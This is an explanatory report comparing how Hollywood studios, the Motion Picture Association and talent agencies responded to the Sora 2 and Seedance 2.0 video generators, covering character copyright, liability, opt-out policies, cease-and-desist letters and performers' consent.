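# Hollywood's Reactions to Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2 Compared

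## The two video generators and the law at issue

Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 are AI models that turn a written description or a few reference pictures into a short video with sound. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. Users of both tools soon made clips of characters that Hollywood studios own, and the studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), publicly held each developer responsible. Actors also objected, mostly to the use of their faces and voices, which copyright does not cover.

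OpenAI shut Sora down in April 2026, while ByteDance kept developing Seedance and signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA that August. Much of the argument in the two disputes was about whether a tool could depict a character until its owner objected, or only after the owner agreed.

### What each company released

OpenAI announced Sora 2 in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), dated 30 September. The first Sora, from February 2024, made silent video. Sora 2 added dialogue and sound effects that match the picture. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) describes the new iPhone app released with it, also called Sora, in which people could make ten-second clips from a prompt or a photo. As on a social network, users scrolled through a feed of each other's clips and remixed them. OpenAI launched the app free, by invitation, in the United States and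 Canada, and gave invited users a website as well.

OpenAI promoted cameos more than any other feature. Users recorded a short video of themselves once so that the app could verify their identity and capture their likeness. They then chose who else could put them in a clip, and could withdraw that permission later. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted the name "cameos" in a blog post on the day of the launch. OpenAI's page now calls the feature "characters", which does not refer to fictional characters.

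Seedance 2.0 takes more kinds of input. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), a user can supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with written instructions, and the model borrows composition, camera movement or sound from them. It can also edit or extend existing footage. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the model could take the camera work from an uploaded video and replace the people in it. This matters to film studios because a user can upload a scene from one of their films, whether or not ByteDance trained on it. ByteDance Seed's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives a clip length of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, with stereo sound.

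ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China inside products it already ran, rather than building a new social network for it: Doubao, its AI assistant; Jimeng, its image and video platform; and Volcano Engine, its cloud service. Screen Daily, a film trade publication, named Doubao and Dreamina, Jimeng's counterpart for users abroad, as products offering the model. Many Americans therefore probably encountered Seedance 2.0 through clips that other people had posted. ByteDance later widened access by adding the model to its video editor CapCut for paying users in regions that included Southeast Asia, Latin America, parts of Europe, Japan and the United States. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported this expansion while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora.

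Seedance 2.0 also rated higher for quality. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous outputs, it led the text-to-video ranking on 8 April 2026 with 1,450 points, against 1,364 for Sora 2 Pro, OpenAI's higher-quality version. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would choose the Seedance clip about 62 times in 100. Seedance's score was preliminary and rested on about a tenth as many votes as Sora's, but the lead was well outside the stated margins of error. ByteDance's own evaluation found a wider gap, with a score of 3.75 out of 5 for motion against 2.69, though a developer's test of its own product deserves less weight than a public vote. DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a Chinese column about AI in film production, reported that ByteDance opened a newer version, Seedance 2.5 4K, to outside developers on 16 November 2026.

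Both launch announcements had a rule for real people, but neither had one for fictional characters. OpenAI required the owner's consent to use a cameo, and ByteDance required identity verification or prior legal authorisation from anyone who wanted to use a real person's portrait as a reference.

### The Motion Picture Association

American film studios founded the Motion Picture Association (MPA) in 1922. It lobbies governments, fights piracy and represents the large studios and streaming companies on copyright. Netflix joined in 2019 and Amazon in 2024, according to the MPA's *Supporting Creators From Script to Screen*.

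The Motion Picture Association's membership changed during these events. Its *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), dated 6 October 2025, lists seven members: Disney, Netflix, Paramount, Sony Pictures, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery, and Prime Video & Amazon MGM Studios. The same seven appear under its statement on Seedance 2.0 of 12 February 2026 (Motion Picture Association, 2026). They were still the members on 17 August, when the association and ByteDance announced the memorandum reported in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026). Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, that Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026 and took the name Skydance. The association's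 *Who We Are* now lists six members: Disney, Netflix, Prime Video & Amazon MGM Studios, Skydance, Sony Pictures and Universal.

Under US law, only someone who holds the rights to a work can sue for infringement. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) does not own the films it defends, so it can issue statements and send warning letters, but the studios have to sue in their own names. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company whose models generate images and video, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The MPA's role was to comment publicly, according to its *Fostering Responsible Innovation*. The Midjourney litigation is the best guide to how the studios' legal theories fare once a defendant answers them.

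### How copyright protects a character

Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may make a cartoon about a sponge on the sea floor, but SpongeBob SquarePants, with his square yellow body, brown shorts and relentless good cheer, is expression, and in 2025 he belonged to Paramount. American courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character separately from the episodes in which it appears. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours said that the character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, remain recognisable from one appearance to the next, and be especially distinctive. A clip that puts SpongeBob in a new scene can therefore infringe even if it repeats no frame of the series.

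A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and show or perform it in public. A video generator can conflict with those rights at three points.

- **Training.** A developer that trains a model on episodes of a series first copies them onto its own servers. That copying may infringe even if the finished model never draws SpongeBob.
- **Generating a clip.** When the model does draw him, the clip may count as a new copy or an unauthorised adaptation, whether or not anyone else ever sees it.
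- **Distributing the clip.** Putting it in a feed or posting it on another site brings in the rights of distribution and public performance. The Sora app combined generating and distributing in one product.

Anyone can see what a clip shows, but a studio usually needs a court's help to learn what a developer copied for training. In the Midjourney case, a magistrate judge approved an arrangement for this on 29 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The arrangement requires the company to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. US copyright law generally reaches only acts inside the United States, so an American court would have more trouble applying it to training on servers in China than to clips that a company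 delivers to American users.

### Who is liable, and the defence of fair use

Direct liability falls on whoever does the copying, even if they didn't mean to infringe. This rule is easy to apply to a photocopier, but it is less clear who makes the copy with a video generator, since the user types the request and the developer's model produces every frame. A studio that sues a developer will say the developer made the clip, and the developer has an incentive to answer that the user did.

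If that answer succeeds, the studio can still claim secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement. Its two main forms are contributory liability, for someone who deliberately helps or encourages the infringement, and vicarious liability, for someone who profits directly from it and had the right and ability to stop it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for internet service providers, a ruling that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) counted among the most important of the half-year. Midjourney has since used the ruling to try to shrink the case against it. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported in August the studios' reply that Midjourney misreads the decision and that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. Unlike an internet provider,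 which carries files its customers choose, a generator makes the picture.

Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. They decide case by case and judge each act separately, so a court might find that training was fair use and still hold that a particular clip infringed. The user who made the clip may also have a defence that the developer lacks, such as parody.

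Midjourney argues that fair use covers training on images of protected characters. *Midjourney* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a dispute over evidence that shows what the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, involves in practice. Midjourney wants the studios' records of their own use of AI, but a judge had ordered the studios to hand over only records about images and video meant for consumers. The company objected that this limit let the studios pick the documents that support their claims of market harm. Midjourney says that if studios also train AI on unlicensed work for internal jobs such as storyboards, that would show the practice is customary in the industry.

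Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said at the Sora 2 launch that OpenAI was opening itself to lawsuits "in particular cases". The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) reported this warning alongside Anthropic's settlement of at least $1.5 billion. That settlement concerned pirated books used to train language models, so it offers little guidance on whether a video generator may depict a copyrighted character.

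Copyright does not protect an actor's face or natural voice, because it covers only works that people create. A performer who finds a copy of themselves in a clip relies mainly on the right of publicity, a state-law right that varies from state to state and limits the commercial use of a person's identity. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas. If a clip shows a film star in costume as a superhero, the studio has a copyright claim to the character and the star has a publicity claim to the face, and permission from one does not bind the other.

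### Opt-out and opt-in

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with an opt-out policy, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Such a policy lets a tool depict a protected character until the owner objects, whereas an opt-in policy requires the owner's consent first. SpongeBob soon appeared in clips made with Sora 2. In one, according to Film Stories' *Sora 2*, he cooks something that looks like crystal meth.

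Suppose a user asks for that scene on the day a tool opens. Under an opt-out policy, the tool makes the clip whether or not Paramount knows about it, and SpongeBob stays available until Paramount notices and objects. The developer then blocks further requests for SpongeBob, but the earlier clips already exist, and copies may have moved to sites the developer does not control.

Under an opt-in policy, the same request fails on the same day. The tool starts to draw SpongeBob only if Paramount later agrees to a licence, perhaps for a fee or with conditions such as no drugs. If Paramount never replies, he stays unavailable.

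Either policy depends on safeguards, the technical measures that enforce it. A tool with an opt-in policy could still produce unauthorized SpongeBob clips if its filter blocked his name but not a request for a yellow sponge in brown shorts. A policy on what a tool may depict also doesn't restrict what its model is trained on. The model may have learned from the series even if the tool blocks every request for SpongeBob.

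### Timeline

The dispute also reached Congress. On 17 March 2026, Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI releases Sora 2 |
| 6 October 2025 | MPA statement on Sora 2 |
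| 11 December 2025 | Disney and OpenAI announce a licence |
| 12 February 2026 | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0; MPA statement |
| 20 February 2026 | MPA cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance |
| 17 March 2026 | Letter from Senators Welch and Blackburn to ByteDance |
| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI closes Sora |
| 17 August 2026 | MPA and ByteDance memorandum of understanding |
| 29 September 2026 | Order on training data in the Midjourney case |
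| 6 October 2026 | Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery become Skydance |
| 16 November 2026 | ByteDance opens Seedance 2.5 4K to developers |

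## The studios' case in October 2025 and in February 2026

The MPA published one short statement about each tool, both from Charles Rivkin, its chairman and chief executive. Rivkin commented on Sora 2 on 6 October 2025, six days after its release, and on Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, the day ByteDance launched it. He invoked "well-established copyright law" both times, but he accused the two companies of different things and asked more of ByteDance.

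### The two statements, clause by clause

The Motion Picture Association's October headline referred neutrally to OpenAI's "recent release", while its February headline called on ByteDance to cease its infringing activity. The clauses below differ in the same way.

| Clause | Sora 2, 6 October 2025 | Seedance 2.0, 12 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What infringes | Videos that "have proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media" | The service, which "has engaged in unauthorized use" |
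| Whose works | "our members' films, shows, and characters" | "U.S. copyrighted works" |
| Safeguards | OpenAI will "soon" give owners more control, but prevention is OpenAI's job | ByteDance launched "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" |
| Demand | "immediate and decisive action" | "immediately cease its infringing activity" |
| Jobs | No mention | Copyright law "underpins millions of American jobs" |

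In October, Rivkin complained about videos on OpenAI's own service and on other social media. He didn't say who had made them, although Sora generates a clip only when a user asks for one. He wanted OpenAI to accept that it was responsible for preventing infringement on Sora. Film companies have made much the same demand of video platform operators for years. In February, he accused Seedance 2.0 itself and didn't mention users.

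The October wording could support a claim of direct or secondary liability, since a company may fail to prevent copying by its own model or by its users. The February wording points to direct liability. A press statement does not commit anyone to a legal theory, but within a week the studios' own lawyers were making a similar argument.

OpenAI had several ways to take "immediate and decisive action" without closing Sora. It could improve its filters, remove clips faster or switch to an opt-in policy. Rivkin told ByteDance to stop, but didn't say how far he meant that to go. If Seedance infringes whenever it draws a studio's character, ByteDance would at least have to stop it from drawing those characters. A strict reader at the company might have concluded that it had to withdraw the tool until it could guarantee this.

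In his October statement, Rivkin was also responding to a promise from OpenAI. TheWrap's *MPA Calls on OpenAI to Take ‘Immediate and Decisive Action’* reported that on Friday 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised owners finer control over how Sora used their characters. Rivkin put the word "soon" in quotation marks and objected that OpenAI remained responsible for preventing infringement, however many controls it gave owners. ByteDance had made no such promise by 12 February, so he could only criticise what it had released.

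OpenAI was arguably more brazen about safeguards, since its opt-out policy deliberately allowed the studios' characters, while ByteDance had announced no policy on them. Yet Rivkin used the phrase about missing safeguards only against ByteDance.

Rivkin wrote that copyright law supports millions of jobs. He did not claim that Seedance had put anyone out of work, which he could hardly have known on launch day. He also called Seedance a "Chinese AI service", though in October he had not mentioned the nationality of OpenAI or the films.

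Rivkin cited no clip, character or count in either statement to support "proliferated" and "on a massive scale". For Sora 2, reporters supplied examples. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* described an early trend of putting SpongeBob in police body-camera footage of a traffic stop, where he swears and speeds away. After OpenAI tightened its filters on 3 October, the site's reporter still got Sora to produce a dancing Godzilla and a chase with TIE fighters through a trench like the Death Star's. Godzilla belongs to Toho, a Japanese company outside the MPA, but the TIE fighters belong to Disney, so the MPA had good reason to treat the problem as unsolved.

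Neither statement mentions training. Rivkin discussed only what the tools produced and what the companies had failed to prevent, but the studios' letters to ByteDance went further.

### What the studios told OpenAI about opting out

Some studios knew about the opt-out policy before the public did. Lee and Masunaga reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* that OpenAI executives had spoken to studios and talent agencies before the launch. According to two unnamed sources, the executives said that owners had to say which properties they wanted kept out of Sora 2. TheWrap, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the notice came a few days before the announcement.

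eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that OpenAI also refused blanket requests, in which an artist or studio would opt out a whole catalogue at once. A company like Disney, with about a century of characters, therefore had to draw up a very long list within days and risked leaving some out.

Disney wrote to OpenAI and told it to exclude all of Disney's works. In the passage TheWrap quoted, Disney called OpenAI's unauthorised copying, distribution, display and performance of those works infringement, and said it "is not required to 'opt out' of inclusion of its works". eWeek, citing Reuters, nevertheless reported that Disney had opted out.

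The two accounts are compatible. Disney wanted its characters off Sora, and telling OpenAI so was the quickest way to get that. But it denied that it had to opt out, because it did not want anyone to conclude that its silence would have meant consent, or that a character missing from a list was available. Its demand for a total exclusion was also the kind of blanket request that OpenAI reportedly refused to process.

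Warner Bros. Discovery took the same position in public. It told the Los Angeles Times that "decades of enforceable copyright law" establish that "content owners do not need to 'opt out' to prevent infringing uses". TheWrap, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the company had already told OpenAI privately that characters from its animated series *Rick and Morty* were getting past Sora's filters. The company declined to comment when TheWrap asked whether it might sue.

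Spokespeople for the other major studios didn't answer TheWrap's questions. Paramount's silence is the most noticeable, because SpongeBob appeared in so many videos during Sora's first week, but it doesn't show that Paramount was content. The MPA spoke for all seven members on 6 October, and studios often write to technology companies without telling the press. Studios may therefore have sent OpenAI more letters than the one that is known.

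The two studios that did speak had a strong legal position on who has to act. A copyright owner can sue an infringer without warning anyone first. Ray Seilie, an entertainment litigator whom Lee and Masunaga interviewed, made a similar point about people who use others' material: "If they use it, they use it at their own risk." But the studios' argument doesn't address whether a given use infringes. Warner Bros. Discovery referred to "infringing uses" without specifying which clips infringed, so its statement would remain true even if a court found that some Sora clips, such as parodies, were fair use.

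### Five letters to ByteDance in six days

Between 13 and 18 February 2026, five studios sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, which are lawyers' demands that alleged infringement stop. Such a letter doesn't start a court case, but a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the alleged infringement.

| Studio and date | Who wrote | Works at issue | Main reported demands |
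|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, 13 February | David Singer, outside lawyer | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin | Stop infringing; add safeguards |
| Paramount Skydance, 14 February | Gabriel Miller, head of intellectual property | *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Star Trek*, *The Godfather*, *Dora the Explorer*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender* | Stop training on and generating its works; take down infringing results |
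| Warner Bros. Discovery, 17 February | Wayne Smith, legal executive | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings* | Add safeguards; stop training on its works; identify datasets |
| Netflix, 17 February | Mindy LeMoine, director of litigation | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton*, *KPop Demon Hunters* | Stop generating; remove and list infringements; end outside companies' access |
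| Sony Pictures, 18 February | Jill Ratner, general counsel | *Breaking Bad*, the *Spider-Verse* films | Remove its works from training data; build in effective controls |

Disney sent ByteDance the first letter, one day after the launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that Singer accused ByteDance of packaging Seedance "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters". He called this a "virtual smash-and-grab" and said that the attached examples, which included clips users had already spread on social media, were only "the tip of the iceberg". Singer also wrote that Seedance had been available for "a few days", so some people must have had it before its official launch on the Thursday.

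"Library" is a figure of speech for the model's ability to draw Darth Vader on request, since a trained model stores numerical settings rather than pictures. Disney's underlying accusation is that ByteDance copied its works to train the model and then sold the result. Singer's word "willful" matters legally because a US court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed willfully, compared with a usual maximum of $30,000. It therefore helps a studio to have said early on that the company knew what it was doing.

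Paramount wrote to ByteDance on the Saturday. According to Resonate's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* (2026), Miller addressed the letter to Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, and accused the company of "blatant infringement". The letter also covered Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* reported that Paramount called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained on its properties and said that doing so without consent was unlawful. The letter listed SpongeBob among seven franchises, although Paramount had made no public complaint of its own four months earlier, when Sora videos showed him swearing at traffic police.

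Smith's letter for Warner Bros. Discovery directly addressed who was to blame. ByteDance had announced the day before that it would work against unauthorised use "by users". In the passages printed in TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, 'Game of Thrones'*, Smith replied that users were "merely building on the foundation of infringement already laid by ByteDance". He wrote that Seedance came loaded with the studio's characters and called this "a deliberate design choice". He also reminded ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who had once held the same post at Warner Bros., that these were "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters* also lists *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings* among the Warner properties that users had put into clips.

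Netflix wrote on the same Tuesday and used the harshest language. LeMoine called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine", and TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’* described her letter as the first direct threat of litigation from a studio. She also wrote that ByteDance was treating Netflix's property as "public domain clip art", a phrase Axios had quoted from Disney's letter four days earlier.

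LeMoine pointed to clips that reproduced a particular costume from *Bridgerton*, the "Lady in Silver" gown that the character Sophie Baek wears. These clips support a copyright claim better than ones that merely look like a Regency romance, since anyone may film a ball in period dress but the gown is a designer's particular expression. She also alleged that ByteDance had promoted such content with *Bridgerton* hashtags through official accounts, including that of BytePlus, its brand for business customers. If she is right, ByteDance itself, rather than its users, was responsible for at least some of the distribution.

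Netflix also addressed fair use before ByteDance could raise it. In the letter, quoted in Briefly's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*, LeMoine argued that the defence does not cover using copyrighted works to build a competing commercial product, "especially one that regurgitates the original". This addresses two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. But LeMoine was arguing Netflix's side, and a court would want to know whether people watch fifteen-second Seedance clips instead of episodes of shows such as *Bridgerton*. The European Commission (2026) described a more likely harm in a note from its intellectual property helpdesk. If anyone can generate scenes and characters that closely resemble a studio's works, the studio will find it harder to control licensing and spin-off products.

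Sony Pictures was the last of the studios to send a letter, which ANI's *Sony Pictures joins protest against Seedance 2.0* (2026) dated to the Wednesday. Ratner wrote a little more cautiously than the others, referring to clips "reportedly generated by the model", but she was no more patient. ByteDance had promised better safeguards two days earlier. TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood's Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance* quoted her as calling the decision to release the model without them "telling" and saying that Sony would not tolerate "delayed or half-baked measures". Sony's claim also overlaps with Disney's. Disney's Marvel owns the character Spider-Man, while Sony makes the *Spider-Verse* films, so a single clip could give both companies a complaint. Users also combined different studios' characters, in clips that set Marvel's Thanos against Warner's Superman.

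Several studios asked for changes that a filter cannot make. Paramount and Sony wanted their works removed from the training process, and so did Netflix, according to Variety India's *Netflix calls ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 A ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Deleting *Breaking Bad* from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. ByteDance would have to train a new model without the series, which costs far more than blocking requests for Walter White, or use experimental methods for making a model forget, which don't work reliably.

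The studios also wanted information that only ByteDance had. Warner demanded that ByteDance identify its datasets and deal with any licensing of the model to other companies, according to Particle's *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*, a machine-written news summary and so a weak source. Netflix asked for an account of all infringements. Midjourney did not agree to anything similar until it was in court, and the studios could not force ByteDance to answer a letter.

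Some reports say six studios sent letters, but they may have counted the MPA's letter as one of the six. The lists that Axios, the Los Angeles Times and The Decoder published after the letters went out all name the same five studios. Universal and Amazon are the only MPA members without a reported letter of their own. Universal, however, was already suing Midjourney and, together with Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery, the Chinese video company MiniMax.

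### The MPA's letter of 20 February

On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter of its own. It was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, which means that OpenAI had not received one over Sora 2. The MPA told Rogovin that it now needed "far more than general statements", and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing the specific steps it had taken. The MPA called the letter a "collective industry response", according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

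The association wrote much more here than Rivkin's three sentences of 12 February, and it used the extra space to make an argument. The steps below come from the passages in Davies's Los Angeles Times report, *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.

1. ByteDance trained its model on the member studios' works without their consent.
2. ByteDance released the service without guardrails.
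3. ByteDance, by its own conduct, copied and distributed material that infringes the studios' rights.
4. Infringement is therefore "a feature, not a bug" of Seedance, and ByteDance is wrong to describe it as misuse by users.

The studios inferred their claim about training from clips, because none of them had seen ByteDance's training data. If a user types only the name Grogu and gets back the right ears, eyes and robe, the model must have learned from pictures of Grogu, and the studios know whether they ever licensed any. That inference is convincing, but it doesn't establish where the pictures came from. Trailers, posters, fan art and photographs of toys are all over the web, and a model could learn a great deal from them without a single pirated film. The clips therefore don't establish Disney's claim of a "pirated library."

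Users can upload reference images and video to Seedance, which also makes it harder to infer from a clip what the model was trained on. The MPA called training on its members' works "a necessary first step toward its production of infringing output", but the tool might animate an uploaded character that was not in its training data. Viewers of a clip on social media usually can't tell what its maker uploaded. To rule out uploads as the source, the studios would need the training records or examples made from text alone.

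The studios also asserted that training without consent breaks the law, and Paramount wrote as though this were settled. Midjourney is contesting that claim in court, and ByteDance could also argue that American law doesn't apply to training in China.

The studios had better support for their claims about safeguards. Their letters and the reports on them name about twenty characters and franchises from five companies, all of which appeared in clips within a week of the launch. A working filter for famous characters would have blocked Superman. But "without guardrails" is an overstatement, because ByteDance already had a rule about real people's portraits and spoke of strengthening its "current safeguards". Rivkin's earlier phrase, "without meaningful safeguards", is easier to defend. The examples also don't show how often Seedance refused requests, since people rarely post refusals.

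Smith had tried to infer intent from the missing safeguards. He asked why guardrails were absent on the day of release if ByteDance could add them "so quickly and easily". At that point, ByteDance had only promised to add them. Three days later, the MPA wrote that its review of social media was still finding infringing clips. Some of those clips may have been old, and ByteDance may not have tried very hard yet, but the finding does not support the idea that guardrails were quick and easy to add.

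Most of the examples are evidence of ByteDance's own conduct only if the company, rather than the user, makes the clips. No court had decided that question for Seedance, but the MPA assumed that the company does. Netflix's allegation about the BytePlus account doesn't depend on the answer, because an employee or agent of ByteDance must have chosen to post there. It is the strongest evidence in the letters of ByteDance's own conduct, but it concerns the promotion of a few clips and can't by itself support a charge of "pervasive and widespread" infringement.

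The phrase "a feature, not a bug" may mean that ByteDance wanted people to make clips of Spider-Man because such clips advertise the product. Warner Bros. Discovery believed this. According to The Decoder, the studio described a habit among AI companies of infringing first, for the marketing, and adding safeguards once lawyers get involved. The phrase may also mean only that a model trained on famous characters and released without a filter will predictably produce them, whether or not ByteDance wanted it to. The clips support this weaker reading well. For the stronger reading, the studios offered the BytePlus posts, the timing of the safeguards and their own suspicion.

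The weaker reading is enough for a direct infringement claim, which doesn't require intent. Intent would matter for wilful damages. It would also matter if a court decided that users make the clips, because the studios would then have to rely on secondary liability. The Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability a month after the letter, which made evidence of deliberate promotion more useful to the studios.

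Most of this argument would also apply to Sora 2. OpenAI had also released a model that could draw SpongeBob, and it distributed the clips through its own app, which makes the point about the company's own conduct easier to prove. Steven Stein, an entertainment litigator, told TheWrap in October that Sora 2's videos were doing the same thing Midjourney was being sued for. When The Decoder reported Warner's complaint about infringing first and adding safeguards later, it said OpenAI had used the same tactic more than once. But in October the MPA had not publicly made this argument to OpenAI.

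### How far the two responses differed

Counting from the official launch dates, the two responses compare as follows.

| Measure | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to MPA statement | 6 days | Same day |
| Studios known to have sent a letter | 1 (Disney) | 5 |
| Other known studio complaints | Warner Bros. Discovery, in private and to the press | None needed to complete the count |
| MPA cease-and-desist letter | None | 8 days after launch |
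| Deadline for a reply | None reported | 27 February, set by the MPA |
| Public threat to sue | None reported | Netflix |
| Studio lawsuit over the tool | None known | None known |

The difference in the number of letters is the least certain of these figures, because a studio may have sent OpenAI a letter that was never reported. The MPA's letter is firmer evidence of escalation, because the association had never before sent such a letter to a major AI company.

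No studio is known to have gone to court over either tool. In October 2025 Lee and Masunaga saw the start of "a bruising legal fight" between OpenAI and Hollywood, but two months later Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI. The European Commission's helpdesk noted in early March 2026 that the dispute over Seedance 2.0 had produced letters and public pressure but no notable lawsuit. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report on the August agreement, traced the agreement to the MPA's February letter and mentioned no lawsuit.

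The studios had already sued the AI companies Midjourney and MiniMax, but they also had reason to think that a letter might be enough. Axios noted that Character.AI, a chatbot company, changed how it used Disney's characters after Disney wrote to it in September 2025, and that Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos after a letter that December. Smith, though angry at Rogovin, wrote that the promised safeguards were a sign that the companies might settle the matter "business to business".

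ByteDance faces a separate lawsuit in the United States over AI training. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported on 6 October 2026 that the company must answer claims that it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, another of its video generators.

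## The performers' case: consent for faces and voices

Actors had a separate complaint about both tools, because studios own characters but not actors' likenesses. Disney can license Darth Vader to a technology company, but without an actor's consent it generally can't license that actor's face or voice for clips that users write. Studios and performers both wanted developers to get consent for everything they depicted. Under that rule, the permissions needed would vary from clip to clip.

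| What the clip shows | Studio that must agree | Performer who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, masked and silent | Disney | None |
| SpongeBob speaking in his usual voice | Paramount | His voice actor |
| Walter White with Bryan Cranston's face | Sony Pictures | Cranston |
| Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop | None | Cruise and Pitt |

### Sora's rule for living people

Before it launched Sora 2, OpenAI treated characters and people's likenesses separately, and characters came under the opt-out policy. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said its general approach was "to treat likeness and copyright distinctly", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*.

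OpenAI said in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) that it would not let users generate living public figures from a text prompt, and would block any other living person who had not consented through a cameo. It also restricted uploads of video and of realistic images of people. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), anyone who recorded a cameo could see and delete every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts.

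On paper, actors already had the opt-in policy that the studios were demanding for characters, but OpenAI published no figure for how well it worked. The System Card gives test results for six categories of harmful content, including a 98.4% success rate at blocking sexual content that used someone's likeness. None measures how often Sora refused to depict an actor who had never opted in.

Consent through a cameo was also broad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let other people use his cameo, and they made videos of him facing police over an invented hit-and-run and causing a scene on a plane. Paul seemed to enjoy them. An actor who makes a living by choosing parts might want to approve each clip before it is made, and deleting it afterwards is a poor substitute.

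OpenAI later loosened the rule for private individuals. SecurityBrief UK reported that users could make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented. This relied on the user's word, whereas a cameo required the person to take part.

### What the talent agencies wanted

WME, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, told OpenAI that it was opting out all its clients, although OpenAI had said that it would not depict public figures without their agreement. Chris Jacquemin, WME's chief digital officer, wrote that the refusal applied whether or not the owners of works associated with those clients had also opted out. Even if a studio allowed OpenAI to use a character, WME still refused the use of the actor's face. Lee wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the decision essentially put OpenAI on notice that it had no authorisation. That would make it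 harder for OpenAI to claim later that it had misunderstood.

Creative Artists Agency (CAA) made a wider demand on 8 October 2025. In a statement printed in TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI’s Sora*, it called "control, permission for use and compensation" a fundamental right of the people it represents, who include writers and directors as well as actors. A filter that blocked every client would satisfy only part of this demand, because CAA also wanted clients to be able to permit use for a fee. CAA said it was open to hearing OpenAI's solutions.

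United Talent Agency (UTA) also called for both consent and payment, and described use without either as "exploitation, not innovation", according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that CAA and UTA had opted their clients out as well. IQ Magazine's *Talent agencies hit out at OpenAI’s Sora 2* reported an opt-out only by WME and described CAA and UTA as critics, which fits those two agencies' published statements better.

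### "Opt-out isn't consent"

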